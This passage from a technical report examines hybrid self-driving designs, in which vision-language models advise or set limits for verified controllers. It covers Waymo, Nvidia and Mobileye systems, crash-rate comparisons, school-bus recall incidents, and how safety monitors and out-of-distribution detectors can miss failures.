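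Dropping advice protects the car only if the fast planner can drive adequately alone. In AsyncDriver it can, because the developers trained it independently before connecting the language model. But Li and colleagues trained their action network from the start to use the large model's features, and they did not report how it drives without those features.

### Letting a VLM set the limits

*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026; a different Yang and Li) uses a VLM with 8 billion parameters to set limits on what the car may do, whereas advice in the designs so far influences what the car tries to do. Every two seconds, the VLM labels the front camera image by road surface (dry, wet or snow), weather, day or night, and amount of street lighting. A fixed table converts the surface label into a friction coefficient *μ* of 0.8, 0.4 or 0.2. The other labels give a visibility score *o* between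 0 and 1.

These two numbers define a safety envelope, the set of accelerations and steering angles that the controller may use. The envelope has three parts. The first is a limit on grip:

√(*a*ₓ² + *a*ᵧ²) ≤ *μg*

where *a*ₓ is the acceleration or braking, *a*ᵧ is the sideways acceleration in a bend, and *g* is gravity. A car that brakes hard on snow therefore has little grip left for turning. In a bend with a radius of 50 metres, this limit allows 71 km/h on a dry road and 36 km/h on snow.

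The second part is the RSS following distance, with the car's own braking limited to *μg* and an extra margin of (*d*₀ + *τv*)(1 − *o*)^*α*. Here *v* is the speed, *o* measures visibility, and *d*₀, *τ* and *α* are constants. The margin is zero in perfect visibility and grows as visibility worsens. The third part applies similar reasoning to the edges of the lane. A conventional controller then picks the best action inside the envelope 20 times a second.

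Yang and colleagues compared this with a controller that had the same envelope but always assumed a dry road and good visibility. In CARLA, both followed another car that braked suddenly to a stop. The fixed controller succeeded in 44 of 54 runs and the adaptive one in all 54. On snowy roads with no car ahead, the fixed controller kept the car in its lane in 6 of 18 runs and the adaptive one in all 18, by slowing before the bends. In good conditions the two drove almost identically. In steady traffic, the adaptive car kept an average gap of 24 metres in clear daylight and 48 metres on the darkest night.

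This overcomes much of the difficulty that Koopman and colleagues found with RSS, which is that limits cautious enough for ice are unusable on a summer day. It also uses the VLM for a task it can do slowly, because the weather usually changes more slowly than the traffic.

### Do earlier designs lack a guarantee?

Yang and colleagues reviewed earlier uses of vision-language models (VLMs) in driving, including DriveVLM, and concluded that "none of them carries a safety guarantee within the system's structure". According to them, the VLM's understanding in these systems influences the car's decisions but never its safety limits.

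The claim is reasonable for the systems they list but too strong for hybrids in general. Under stated assumptions, Simplex designs guarantee safety for any complex controller, including a VLM. Chen and colleagues' planner, also from 2026, has a hard limit that requires the controller to keep every planned position at least a set distance from every obstacle, whatever the language model advises. This is weaker than a Simplex guarantee, because the plan covers only three seconds and need not end in a state from which the car can stay safe. But the limit is built into the system, so bad advice from the language model cannot remove it.

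The new part of *VLM-CASE* seems to be that a VLM supplies the numbers in a formal safety model while the car drives. Researchers had already adapted RSS limits to changing conditions, but without using a VLM. The drawback is that the guarantee now holds only if the VLM's labels are correct.

The envelope may also fail when the labels change. Its formula for following distance permits no action if the gap is already too short. Suppose a car is following another at 72 km/h with a gap of 24 metres. With a half-second reaction time and the other values used earlier for RSS, the required gap is about 13 metres at the dry-road friction and 98 metres at the snow friction. When the label switches from "dry" to "snow", the car is suddenly 74 metres too close, and no steering or braking command satisfies the formula. Standard RSS requires the car to brake in this situation, and an engineer would have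 to add a similar rule to the envelope.

### When the VLM is late or wrong

The VLM takes 1.18 seconds to produce its labels and starts every two seconds, so the labels in use are between 1.2 and 3.2 seconds old. At 90 km/h, the highest speed in the tests, the car covers up to 80 metres in that time. A front camera may show snow well before the car reaches it, which gives the VLM some time to update its labels, but not if the snow begins round a bend or at the end of a tunnel. The experiments do not show how the system would handle such a change, because the road surface, weather and light stayed the same throughout each run.

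The results show indirectly what a wrong label would do. The controller with the fixed envelope behaved as if a VLM had reported "dry" and "clear" throughout. On snow, it succeeded in half the runs behind a braking car and a third of the runs on an empty road. In every failed run, the envelope was working correctly but permitted more braking and steering than the tyres could deliver.

After extra training on images from the CARLA simulator, the VLM labelled the road surface correctly in 99.43 per cent of test images, which came from the same simulator. At one image every two seconds, that would mean about ten wrong labels per hour of driving, although the errors would probably come in clusters. Without the extra training, the model mislabelled nearly one image in six, which gives some idea of what might happen on real roads that look unlike the simulated ones.

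The choice of labels can itself cause errors, because none of the four is for ice. The best match for a thin, clear layer of ice might be "wet". The envelope would then be based on a stopping distance of about 25 metres from 50 km/h, whereas the car would need 96 metres at the braking rate of 1 metre per second squared used in the earlier example of an icy road. A VLM may well have learned enough about frost, shaded bridges and cold mornings to infer that there might be ice, but it cannot report this with the four labels. Limiting the VLM to these labels makes its advice easy to check, but discards much of the broad knowledge that the general system was meant to provide.

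Designers can reduce the danger by treating advice that calls for more caution differently from advice that calls for less. A false warning of snow slows the car unnecessarily, while a false report of a dry road can put it in a ditch. The envelope could therefore tighten as soon as one image suggests snow, as long as the car slows gradually, and loosen only after several images in a row show a dry surface. The same rule applies to the officer at the crossing. Advice to wait can stay in force until something replaces it, but permission to drive through a red light should expire within a second or two, because the officer may have stopped waving.

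The car can also check the labels against friction estimates from existing methods, which use wheel slip and the car's response to steering. These methods are accurate only once the tyres are working fairly hard, and they measure the road under the car, not the road ahead, which is why Yang and colleagues turned to a camera. They would still be useful as a second source because they do not depend on the camera or the VLM. If the VLM reports a dry road and the wheels start to slip, the driving module can lower its grip estimate within a few control cycles, without waiting up to three seconds for the next label.

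## Hybrid and single-network designs in vehicles on the road

Most of the advising systems described so far drove only in simulators or on recorded scenes. Waymo runs a hybrid on public roads with nobody at the wheel, and Nvidia, Mercedes-Benz and Mobileye have announced their own. Tesla, the British start-up Wayve and the Canadian company Waabi are instead developing end-to-end systems, in which one trained network does most or all of the driving. The two groups disagree partly about whether separate parts give a car something that a single well-trained network lacks, which bears on premise 3.

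### How Waymo's model drives

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a post from December 2025, describes a large model with three parts:

1. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. It produces a list of objects and also embeddings, which are long strings of numbers that hold what a network has worked out.
2. A driving VLM interprets camera images of rare or complicated scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. Waymo trained it using Google's Gemini model and then adapted it with driving data.
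3. A world decoder takes the output of both, predicts what other road users will do, and generates a trajectory.

The encoder handles fast reactions, and the VLM handles slower reasoning. Waymo's August 2026 post *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* says VLMs are too slow for real-time control and lack spatial awareness on their own. The VLM therefore gives the rest of the system "hints". Waymo's example is a police officer directing traffic by hand at the scene of a collision.

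A slide in Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, shows that the hints include embeddings, the hardest kind of advice for engineers to check.

Waymo trains the whole model end to end, so an error in the final trajectory can lead to corrections in every part, including the earliest stages of vision. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout in a form that other software can read. This is a compromise between hybrid and single-network designs, since the decoder receives the rich embeddings while a monitor receives a list of objects to measure.

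### Large teachers and small students

The full model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains a smaller model to imitate it, a process called distillation.

In the usual form of distillation, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities as well as its final choice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a teacher looks at a junction and gives a probability of 0.70 to waiting, 0.28 to creeping forward and 0.02 to driving on. A recording of a human driver would show the student only that the driver waited. The teacher's numbers also show that creeping forward was nearly as good and that driving on was a bad idea. Training then adjusts the student to reduce

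*L* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the teacher's probability for option *i* and *q*ᵢ is the student's. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match.

The teacher is used to train the onboard system and does not run in the car. According to Waymo, the onboard system has the same structure as the large model, so a smaller VLM presumably runs in the car and provides some guidance during driving as well. Waymo says distillation preserves the teachers' superior performance but gives no figures for what the students lose. Distillation also copies mistakes, so if the teacher consistently misreads a gesture, a student that matches it perfectly will misread it too.

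Waymo distils two other systems from the same model. The Simulator creates traffic for the driving software to practise in, and the Critic grades the driving. When the Critic flags a poor manoeuvre from a real trip, Waymo generates better alternatives, trains the driving software on them, and tests the result in the Simulator before releasing it. General systems thus do much of the work that engineers once did by hand, but before the trip, when errors can still be caught.

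### A backstop that is partly AI

Waymo also uses a separate onboard validation layer to check every trajectory that the driving model proposes. In August 2026 Waymo described this layer as both "AI-based" and "a hard backstop". The layer tests trajectories against physical limits and traffic laws, using reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

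These descriptions can both be accurate, but the layer differs from the verified controllers of control engineering:

| | Simplex with a proven fallback | Waymo's validation layer |
|---|---|---|
| What it tests a proposal against | A recovery region calculated from a model of the machine | Physical limits and traffic laws |
| How it decides | A short calculation | Partly by learned methods |
| Evidence that it works | A proof that holds under stated assumptions | Simulation, testing and experience on the road |
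| What follows a rejection | The simple controller takes over | Not specified in Waymo's posts |

Software can enforce a hard limit without exception, but the limit may depend on an uncertain estimate. Suppose the layer rejects any trajectory that it expects to pass within a metre of a pedestrian. If a learned component wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will stay on the kerb, the layer can approve a trajectory that hits her when she steps off.

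Without a proof, engineers have to measure how often the layer misses a dangerous trajectory. To be 95 per cent confident that it misses no more than one in a thousand, they would need to test it on about 3,000 dangerous trajectories, which a simulator can supply, without a miss. But the result applies only to trajectories like those in the test. A new version of the driving model may make different mistakes, whereas a Simplex proof would still hold after such a change.

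An AI-based layer may still be the better choice for a city. Jackson and colleagues' small, proven monitor could not distinguish a paper bag from a rock, and a robotaxi that stopped for every paper bag would be a nuisance and sometimes a danger. Learned methods can reduce needless stops, but they lack the easy proof that made premise 2 look strong.

Waymo's validation layer presumably has some way to let a car follow an officer's wave through a red light, most obviously by using the VLM's interpretation of the wave. A wrong interpretation could then get past both the driving model and the layer. The two may already share some information, because the world decoder produces both trajectories and signals for validating them.

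### Two driving stacks side by side

At the CES trade show in January 2026, NVIDIA described the driver-assistance software in the new Mercedes-Benz CLA, which it expected to reach US roads by the end of the year. An end-to-end network does the main driving, and a conventional software stack runs beside it as a safety system. Kani says in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the conventional stack provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. If so, it covers more than the RSS modules that take their list of objects from the main system.

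Nvidia's announcements do not explain what happens when the two stacks disagree. The conventional stack may only veto unsafe trajectories, or it may produce its own trajectory and take over, which would require it to be a fairly complete driving system. The choice affects how much of the network's breadth the car can use. If the network steers round a double-parked van by crossing a solid line, and the conventional stack never allows the car to cross one, the car will wait behind the van. Volvo's emergency braking was off in the Tempe crash partly because there was no rule for ranking two sets of commands.

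Nvidia has also released Alpamayo, a family of models that reason step by step about unusual situations. According to Techtime's *NVIDIA's Driving Model Poses a Challenge to Mobileye*, Alpamayo generates a trajectory for the next several seconds and passes it to a conventional control layer, which operates the steering and brakes. This gives the reasoning model more authority than Waymo gives its VLM. Kani presents the parallel safety stack as extra protection for cars that use Alpamayo.

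Kani cites outside assessments as evidence of safety. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, certified Nvidia's process for cybersecurity. TÜV Rheinland assessed the driving software against UN requirements for complex electronic systems. The safety body Euro NCAP named the CLA its best performer of 2025 out of 49 models. Euro NCAP tests functions such as automatic emergency braking, lane keeping and speed assistance, so its award is a good sign for the car but little evidence of whether two stacks drive through a city better than one.

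The CLA's system is also level 2, so a human driver must supervise it, and its crash record will reflect the driver and the software together. *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* (Soares) describes a planned robotaxi version of the larger S-Class, which would also run both stacks in parallel. The robotaxi would be a better test of the software.

### A language model that only gives advice

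Mobileye, the company behind RSS, gives its slow model less power. Mobileye's *Prof. Amnon Shashua at CES 2026* (2026) calls the model VLSA, for vision-language-semantic-action. The model interprets the scene and sends structured guidance to the planner, but it does not produce trajectories or control the car. The company compares it to an adult sitting beside a young driver.

The fast system keeps control of everything critical to safety. Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a "Social Intelligence" Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* reports that the fast system runs dozens of times a second and handles steering, braking and lane keeping. Formal safety layers, in Mobileye's case RSS, limit what it may do. Mobileye trains its driving policy in simplified traffic simulations that place cars, buses and pedestrians with many possible behaviours on real road layouts. The company claims to simulate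 billions of hours of driving overnight.

Of the three hybrids, Mobileye's is closest to the advising arrangement with a verified module underneath. RSS limits the harm that bad advice can do. If VLSA wrongly reported at the crossing that the officer had waved the car on, RSS would still keep the car from entering in front of a vehicle that could not stop.

Mobileye goes further and says that the slow model's decisions "don't affect safety". This seems too strong. At a green light, the officer might raise a hand to hold the car back for a fire engine that the car cannot yet see. If the slow model misses the gesture, it gives no warning, and nothing triggers the fast system to stop until it detects a hazard. RSS would make the car brake once the fire engine appeared, but later than a driver who understood the gesture would.

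Mobileye's *AV Safety* page reports that in May 2026 TÜV SÜD certified the company's safety approach for level 4 vehicles, which can drive without a human in the conditions they were designed for. Its *Autonomous Driving* page says that Mobileye announced its own robotaxi business in June 2026. The company therefore has a direct interest in the claim that a formal safety layer solves the problem, as well as in selling the chips and software that run that layer.

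### The case for a single network

Supporters of end-to-end driving object to the interfaces that engineers design between the stages. A sensing module might describe a traffic officer as an adult with a position and a speed of zero. The camera image also shows her gaze, the angle of her arm and the whistle in her mouth, but the description has no place for these details, so the planner cannot recover them. In an end-to-end system, no engineer has to guess which details will matter. If gestures affect what good drivers do, training will push the network to represent them.

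Supporters of single-network designs also expect them to generalise better. Engineers who move a rule-based system from Phoenix to London have to find every rule that assumed wide roads and driving on the right. A trained network needs new examples, and what it learned about cyclists or roadworks in one city may help in the next.

Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi say their systems are capable of humanlike reasoning. It describes the systems as networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands. That description leaves open whether another component in the vehicle can reject a command, and the answer may well differ between the three companies. Because "end-to-end" describes only how software produces a command, a design can use an end-to-end network and still include a separate safety stack, as Nvidia's does.

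Waymo accepts much of the argument against separate modules. In its August 2026 post, the company says it once had different modules for detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and reading traffic lights, and that this "modular spaghetti" became unmaintainable as the company grew. It now prefers a few large models and wants data, not "brittle human priors", to determine what is relevant. The remaining dispute is over whether to keep a readable list of objects, a separate validation layer, lidar and radar, and detailed maps.

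Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety standard for a fleet of its size. His reasons were that even the best models hallucinate and that a car on the road cannot undo an error and try again.

A larger fleet does encounter rare faults more often. Waymo's fleet had driven a little over 170 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, according to Tsui, and 271 million by June 2026, or about 4 million miles a week. A fault that causes a serious error once in 10 million miles would rarely appear in a small test fleet, but Waymo would encounter it every two or three weeks. Still, Thirumalai did not say what level of safety is required or how far short of it the end-to-end systems fell. His statement also covers only the pure end-to-end systems that Waymo tried, so it is not evidence against a rival's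 network or an end-to-end network with a good monitor.

Each side favours the design that suits its business. Waymo has spent more than 15 years collecting data and building maps, and Axios points out that strict safety standards would favour it. Newer companies would benefit if better AI let them skip that work. Tesla has committed to cameras alone, so conceding that a safe car needs lidar would hurt its business. When Waymo first described its architecture in a post, some of its cars had recently been involved in incidents that killed pets. A spokesperson said the post was meant to show AI researchers how Waymo's technology differs from its competitors', and was not a response to bad press (Jones, 2025, *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*).

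### Waymo's crash record

Since 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Waymo compares its reports with police records of crashes involving human drivers. Its latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

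| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The intervals come from a simple calculation using the number of Waymo crashes implied by the published percentages, which is about 3 in the first row, 183 in the second and 80 in the third. They account for chance but not for errors in the human crash rates. The first interval is wide because it is based on only about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 or so that human drivers would have had. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

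The human rates cover the same counties and leave out freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report to police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent instead of 82. The comparison does not adjust for the time of day, and none of these cities gets much snow.

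Waymo's cars have almost eliminated some kinds of injury crash. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had, and 2 single-vehicle injury crashes instead of 72. The reduction in rear-end crashes was much smaller, with 88 instead of 169, and these now account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

### An outside count

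The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a July preprint covering crashes from 2021 to 2024. In those years companies had to report even light scrapes, which human drivers usually don't report to the police. (NHTSA raised the threshold for companies in June 2025.) The three researchers therefore read descriptions of 977 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, disregarding the cost of the sensors and the company's name on the vehicle. Two of the three had to agree, and they discussed any disagreements.

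They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles and compared them with about 900,000 crash involvements of human drivers over 222 billion miles.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| With injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |
| Hitting the vehicle in front | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.37) |
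| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
| Involving a cyclist | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |

The first two results clearly favour Waymo's cars, which had 68 per cent fewer crashes overall than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer with injuries. The interval for being hit from behind includes 1, so Waymo's cars could be hit from behind as often as human drivers. These crashes matter for a safety module because needless braking is one of their causes. The cyclist figure is based on three crashes and is too uncertain to be useful.

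No Waymo crash in the sample was fatal. At the human rate, 50 million miles would include about one fatal crash, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

About half of the 64 cars were empty when they crashed, so there were fewer people to injure. This helps to explain why the reduction is larger for injuries than for all crashes. It cannot explain the 68 per cent reduction in all crashes, which include those that damaged only property. It is unknown whether anyone was injured in 7 of the 64 crashes. If all seven had involved an injury, Waymo's rate of injury crashes would be about 72 per cent below the human rate.

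IIHS president David Harkey concluded in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers". The researchers judged the crashes independently but relied on Waymo for mileage. They could not calculate crash rates for most other operators, which publish little or no mileage data.

### How much depends on the human drivers

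The two analyses agree closely on the reduction in injury crashes, at 82 and 81 per cent, but they calculate it from very different crash rates. In San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this gap. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive. The two teams also counted injuries in Waymo's crashes differently. Both found a large benefit overall, but for all police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of only 35 per cent. In Austin, where they had data on few Waymo miles, Waymo's rate was 3 per cent higher than the human rate.

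Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object to comparing Waymo's cars with the average human driver, who may be distracted or in an old car. They think the comparison mainly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. If they were right, a narrow module would deserve most of the credit for the reduction in accidents.

The available figures do not support this. According to Waymo, emergency braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car hits the one in front, and these make up about a quarter of all crashes, so it would prevent about one crash in eight. Waymo also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which the insurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. Claims for bodily injury were 92 per cent lower than for human drivers in general, and 90 per cent lower than for human drivers in recent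 models, which usually have newer safety features. Emergency braking with lidar and a view in every direction might do better than the systems in ordinary cars, but it would have to do much better to explain reductions this large.

Philip Koopman told Infobae that combined safety figures can serve as publicity and play down rare situations, minor incidents and embarrassing traffic jams. A crash rate does not include a car that blocks an ambulance, as in the San Francisco power cut, unless there is also a collision.

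### What would isolate the safety layer

These studies compare an entire service with human drivers. Waymo's cars use lidar and detailed maps, and remote workers support them. The cars keep to speed limits and are never impaired by alcohol or fatigue. Any of these could account for part of the reduction, and so could the validation layer. The figures also combine many versions of the software.

A fleet's overall rate of dangerous actions cannot be divided afterwards into the contributions of its driving model and its safety layer. Suppose one company's driving model proposes a dangerous trajectory once every thousand hours, and its safety layer misses one in a thousand of them. Another company's model proposes one every 100,000 hours, but its layer misses one in ten. Both fleets act dangerously once in a million hours. Without the safety layers, the second company would still have a fairly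 good driver, but the first company's cars would act dangerously a hundred times as often.

Comparing Waymo with an end-to-end fleet would not settle the matter either. The fleets would differ in sensors, maps, cities and training as well as in their safety layers, and the end-to-end company would first have to publish its mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across every company that reports to NHTSA. This method can show that one type of crash makes up an unusually large share of a fleet's crashes, but it can't show whether the fleet crashes less overall, because halving every type of crash would leave the mix unchanged.

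The most direct test would be to run identical cars with and without the layer. By the usual statistical standards, each group would have to drive about 35 million miles for the test to detect a doubling of Waymo's injury-crash rate, and about 2.5 billion to detect a 10 per cent rise. Waymo's fleet could drive 35 million miles in a couple of months, but regulators are unlikely to let a company remove a safety device from driverless cars to measure how many more injuries result.

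Simulation is a safer way to run the same test. Whenever the layer rejected a trajectory on the road, engineers could reconstruct the scene and let the simulated car follow its original plan, as Phan and colleagues did when they ran their simulated rover without its safety module. The simulated traffic would have to react to the car, because a recording cannot show whether other drivers would have braked. The engineers would count the crashes the layer prevented, the crashes it caused, and the times it stopped the car unnecessarily. They would also have to examine dangerous trajectories that the layer approved, since looking only at rejections would leave out the dangers it missed. Waymo already has the road logs and a simulator in which traffic reacts. An outside evaluator would need access to both, and would have to check the simulator against real crashes before relying on its results.

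## What the whole inherits from its parts

Researchers cannot yet use crash records to separate a safety layer's effect from that of the rest of a robotaxi service, so much of the case for premise 3 depends on reasoning about how the safety module and the general system would fail. The hybrid may not be as reliable as the module if the module cannot recognise a danger or fails at the same moments as the general system. The hybrid also saves little computing if the module must itself be a general system to check the other one.

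### Clear lanes that a car should not take

Waymo uses a burning vehicle as an example of why its cars need a vision-language model (VLM). Even if the lanes past the fire are clear, the VLM can prompt the car to turn round or take another route. A safety module that checks only distances would approve driving past in an empty lane, because it doesn't measure heat, smoke or the chance that a fuel tank will explode. That approval does no harm if the VLM recognises the fire, but the module will never catch the danger when the VLM misses it.

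This kind of failure has happened on real roads, around school buses. Texas drivers must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and stay stopped. Waymo's cars also had a feature that kept them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. Both rules are sensible, and the bus's lights and stop arm determine which one applies.

In autumn 2025, Waymo's software sometimes tried to make way when it should have waited for a school bus. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account of the fault, describes cars that correctly slowed or stopped for a school bus. The software then calculated that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The feature for making way already existed, but the fault appeared only after a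 software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users intended to do.

Waymo knew of 12 police citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. According to NHTSA, Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, so they received roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. The behaviour was probably more frequent than that, since the first known case did not lead to a citation. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars in November and declared a recall in December.

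None of these cars hit anyone, and Waymo reported that its systems for detecting people and avoiding collisions worked throughout. This favours hybrids, because a narrow safety function can limit the harm from a mistake it cannot detect. But a module checking for collisions could have worked perfectly and still let the cars pass the buses.

A narrow rule against moving while a stop arm is out would have prevented these violations, if the sensors detected the arm. Waymo's fix was similar, and its software no longer prioritizes making way over staying still for a school bus. Engineers can write such a rule once somebody has noticed the conflict, but they wanted a general system to handle conflicts that nobody has noticed yet.

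### Can a module detect its own limits?

A module might not need to interpret a strange scene if it could detect that the scene was strange and then slow down or request help. The usual method is out-of-distribution detection, which compares new inputs with the training data and raises an alarm if they differ too much.

One type of monitor uses a network trained to compress and reconstruct ordinary driving images. It reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests an unfamiliar scene. *EvoEye* (2026) used a monitor of this type as a baseline in tests on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The researchers set each monitor's alarm threshold to allow a false-alarm rate of either 1 or 5 per cent.

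Another version accumulates evidence over time. At each step, the monitor compares how likely the latest prediction error *x* would be in familiar conditions, *f*(*x*), and in unfamiliar ones, *g*(*x*), and updates a running total:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + log(*g*(*x*)/*f*(*x*)))

Ordinary errors keep the total near zero, and a run of unusual ones pushes it over the alarm threshold. Engineers rarely know *g*, because they would have to know in advance what the unfamiliar conditions will be like. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) measured how much this delays the alarm. The alarm took 8.2 steps on average when the monitor had the correct *g* and 12.4 when it had no information about it, with about the same false alarm rate. If a step lasted a tenth of a second, a car at 50 km/h would travel about 17 metres before the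 later alarm. This method therefore suits a lasting change, such as a city where people drive differently, better than an isolated event, such as a single burning car.

Some changes do not show up in images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review of the field, mentions new legislation as one way a system's environment can change. The review treats out-of-distribution detection as one part of monitoring, alongside checks on the sensors, the flow of data and the model's response time.

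Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect guide to failure. A pedestrian detector can miss somebody in an ordinary street and work well in a strange one. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, therefore trained a monitor to predict the failures themselves. It examines each photograph in four steps:

1. A widely used object detector, YOLOv8, looks for people.
2. DINO, a general vision model that learned from unlabelled images, processes the same photograph.
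3. The monitor turns the internal features of each network into a list of 64 numbers, **a** and **b**.
4. It calculates the cosine of the angle between the lists, **a**·**b**/(|**a**||**b**|), and rejects the photograph if the result is below a threshold.

Training pushed the two networks' lists of numbers together when the detector had found everyone in a photograph and apart when it had missed someone. Two random lists of 64 numbers are nearly always close to a right angle to each other, so the monitor should reject an input that neither network can interpret, which is a sensible default for a safety device.

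The researchers set the threshold to give false alarms on 5 per cent of ordinary photographs. They then measured how many people the detector missed in the photographs that each monitor accepted:

| Monitor | Missed in ordinary photographs | Missed in rain, snow or fog | Missed across six unusual kinds of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | – | – |
| Novelty detector (nearest neighbours) | 34.9% | 31.7% | 67.2% |
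| Novelty detector (unusual features) | 34.5% | 32.7% | 67.6% |
| Failure predictor | 15.5% | 28.6% | 65.8% |

The novelty detectors hardly helped with ordinary photographs, where most of the person detector's mistakes were unrelated to novelty. The failure predictor more than halved the misses, but the person detector still missed about one person in six in the photographs the predictor accepted. On the unusual images, which included sketches, cartoons and tattoos as well as bad weather, all three monitors accepted photographs in which the person detector missed about two thirds of the people. Zimmermann and colleagues claim that the failure predictor has a large advantage over novelty detectors on these images too, but its average difference from the nearest-neighbour method is only 1.4 percentage points.

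The test used everyday photographs, not driving footage, and counted a person as missed if the detector drew its box in roughly the wrong place, so the rates on a road could be quite different. Even so, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent is high for a car. If it carried over to driving, the car would be under a false alarm for about a twentieth of the time when nothing was wrong. It could not brake hard each time, but it could slow down a little or consult a slower model.

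This reply is fairly good for the burning vehicle, because fires are rare and a novelty detector has a reasonable chance of flagging one. School buses, however, are familiar. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said its cars encounter thousands of them a week, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. A novelty detector would have had little reason to flag the scene, because the error lay in how the software combined two familiar rules.

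### Asking for help and getting the wrong answer

Detecting a limit is useful only if the person or system that takes over the decision makes a better one. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case in which this did not happen. On 12 January 2026, after the software fix, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended.

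The narrow part correctly detected its limit, stopped safely and consulted a general system, in this case a remote worker, who gave the wrong answer. People have the background knowledge needed to recognise a school bus, but a single answer from someone looking through a car's cameras was not reliable enough to act on alone. Five human drivers in Austin also passed the bus that morning, so they were not a high standard for comparison.

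A car can also detect a problem and respond too weakly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers Waymo cars that, on faster roads, might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable.

The school-bus problem has lasted longer than Waymo expected. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the 2025 fix was adequate, because most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Some of the later incidents may have had other causes, as the one on 12 January did, but NHTSA has not yet determined what caused them.

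### When both parts fail together

Suppose a self-driving car's general system makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and its safety module misses one in 1,000 of those errors. If the two fail independently, the car acts dangerously once in 10 million hours. But if both rely on the same sensors, the module may be more likely to fail when the general system does. If the module misses one in ten of the general system's errors, the car acts dangerously once in 100,000 hours, a hundred times as often.

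Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one condition makes two supposedly separate components fail together. A small number of shared causes can dominate the result. Let *s* be the share of the general system's errors that have a cause which also disables the module, and suppose that the module misses one in 1,000 of the rest. Its overall miss rate is then

*m* = *s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.001

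| Share of errors with a common cause | Module's miss rate | Hours between dangerous actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 5 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1.1% | 910,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 10.1% | 99,000 |

In the last row, making the module ten times better at catching the other errors would raise the interval only from about 99,000 hours to 100,000. The company would do much better to spend the money on a separate sensor.

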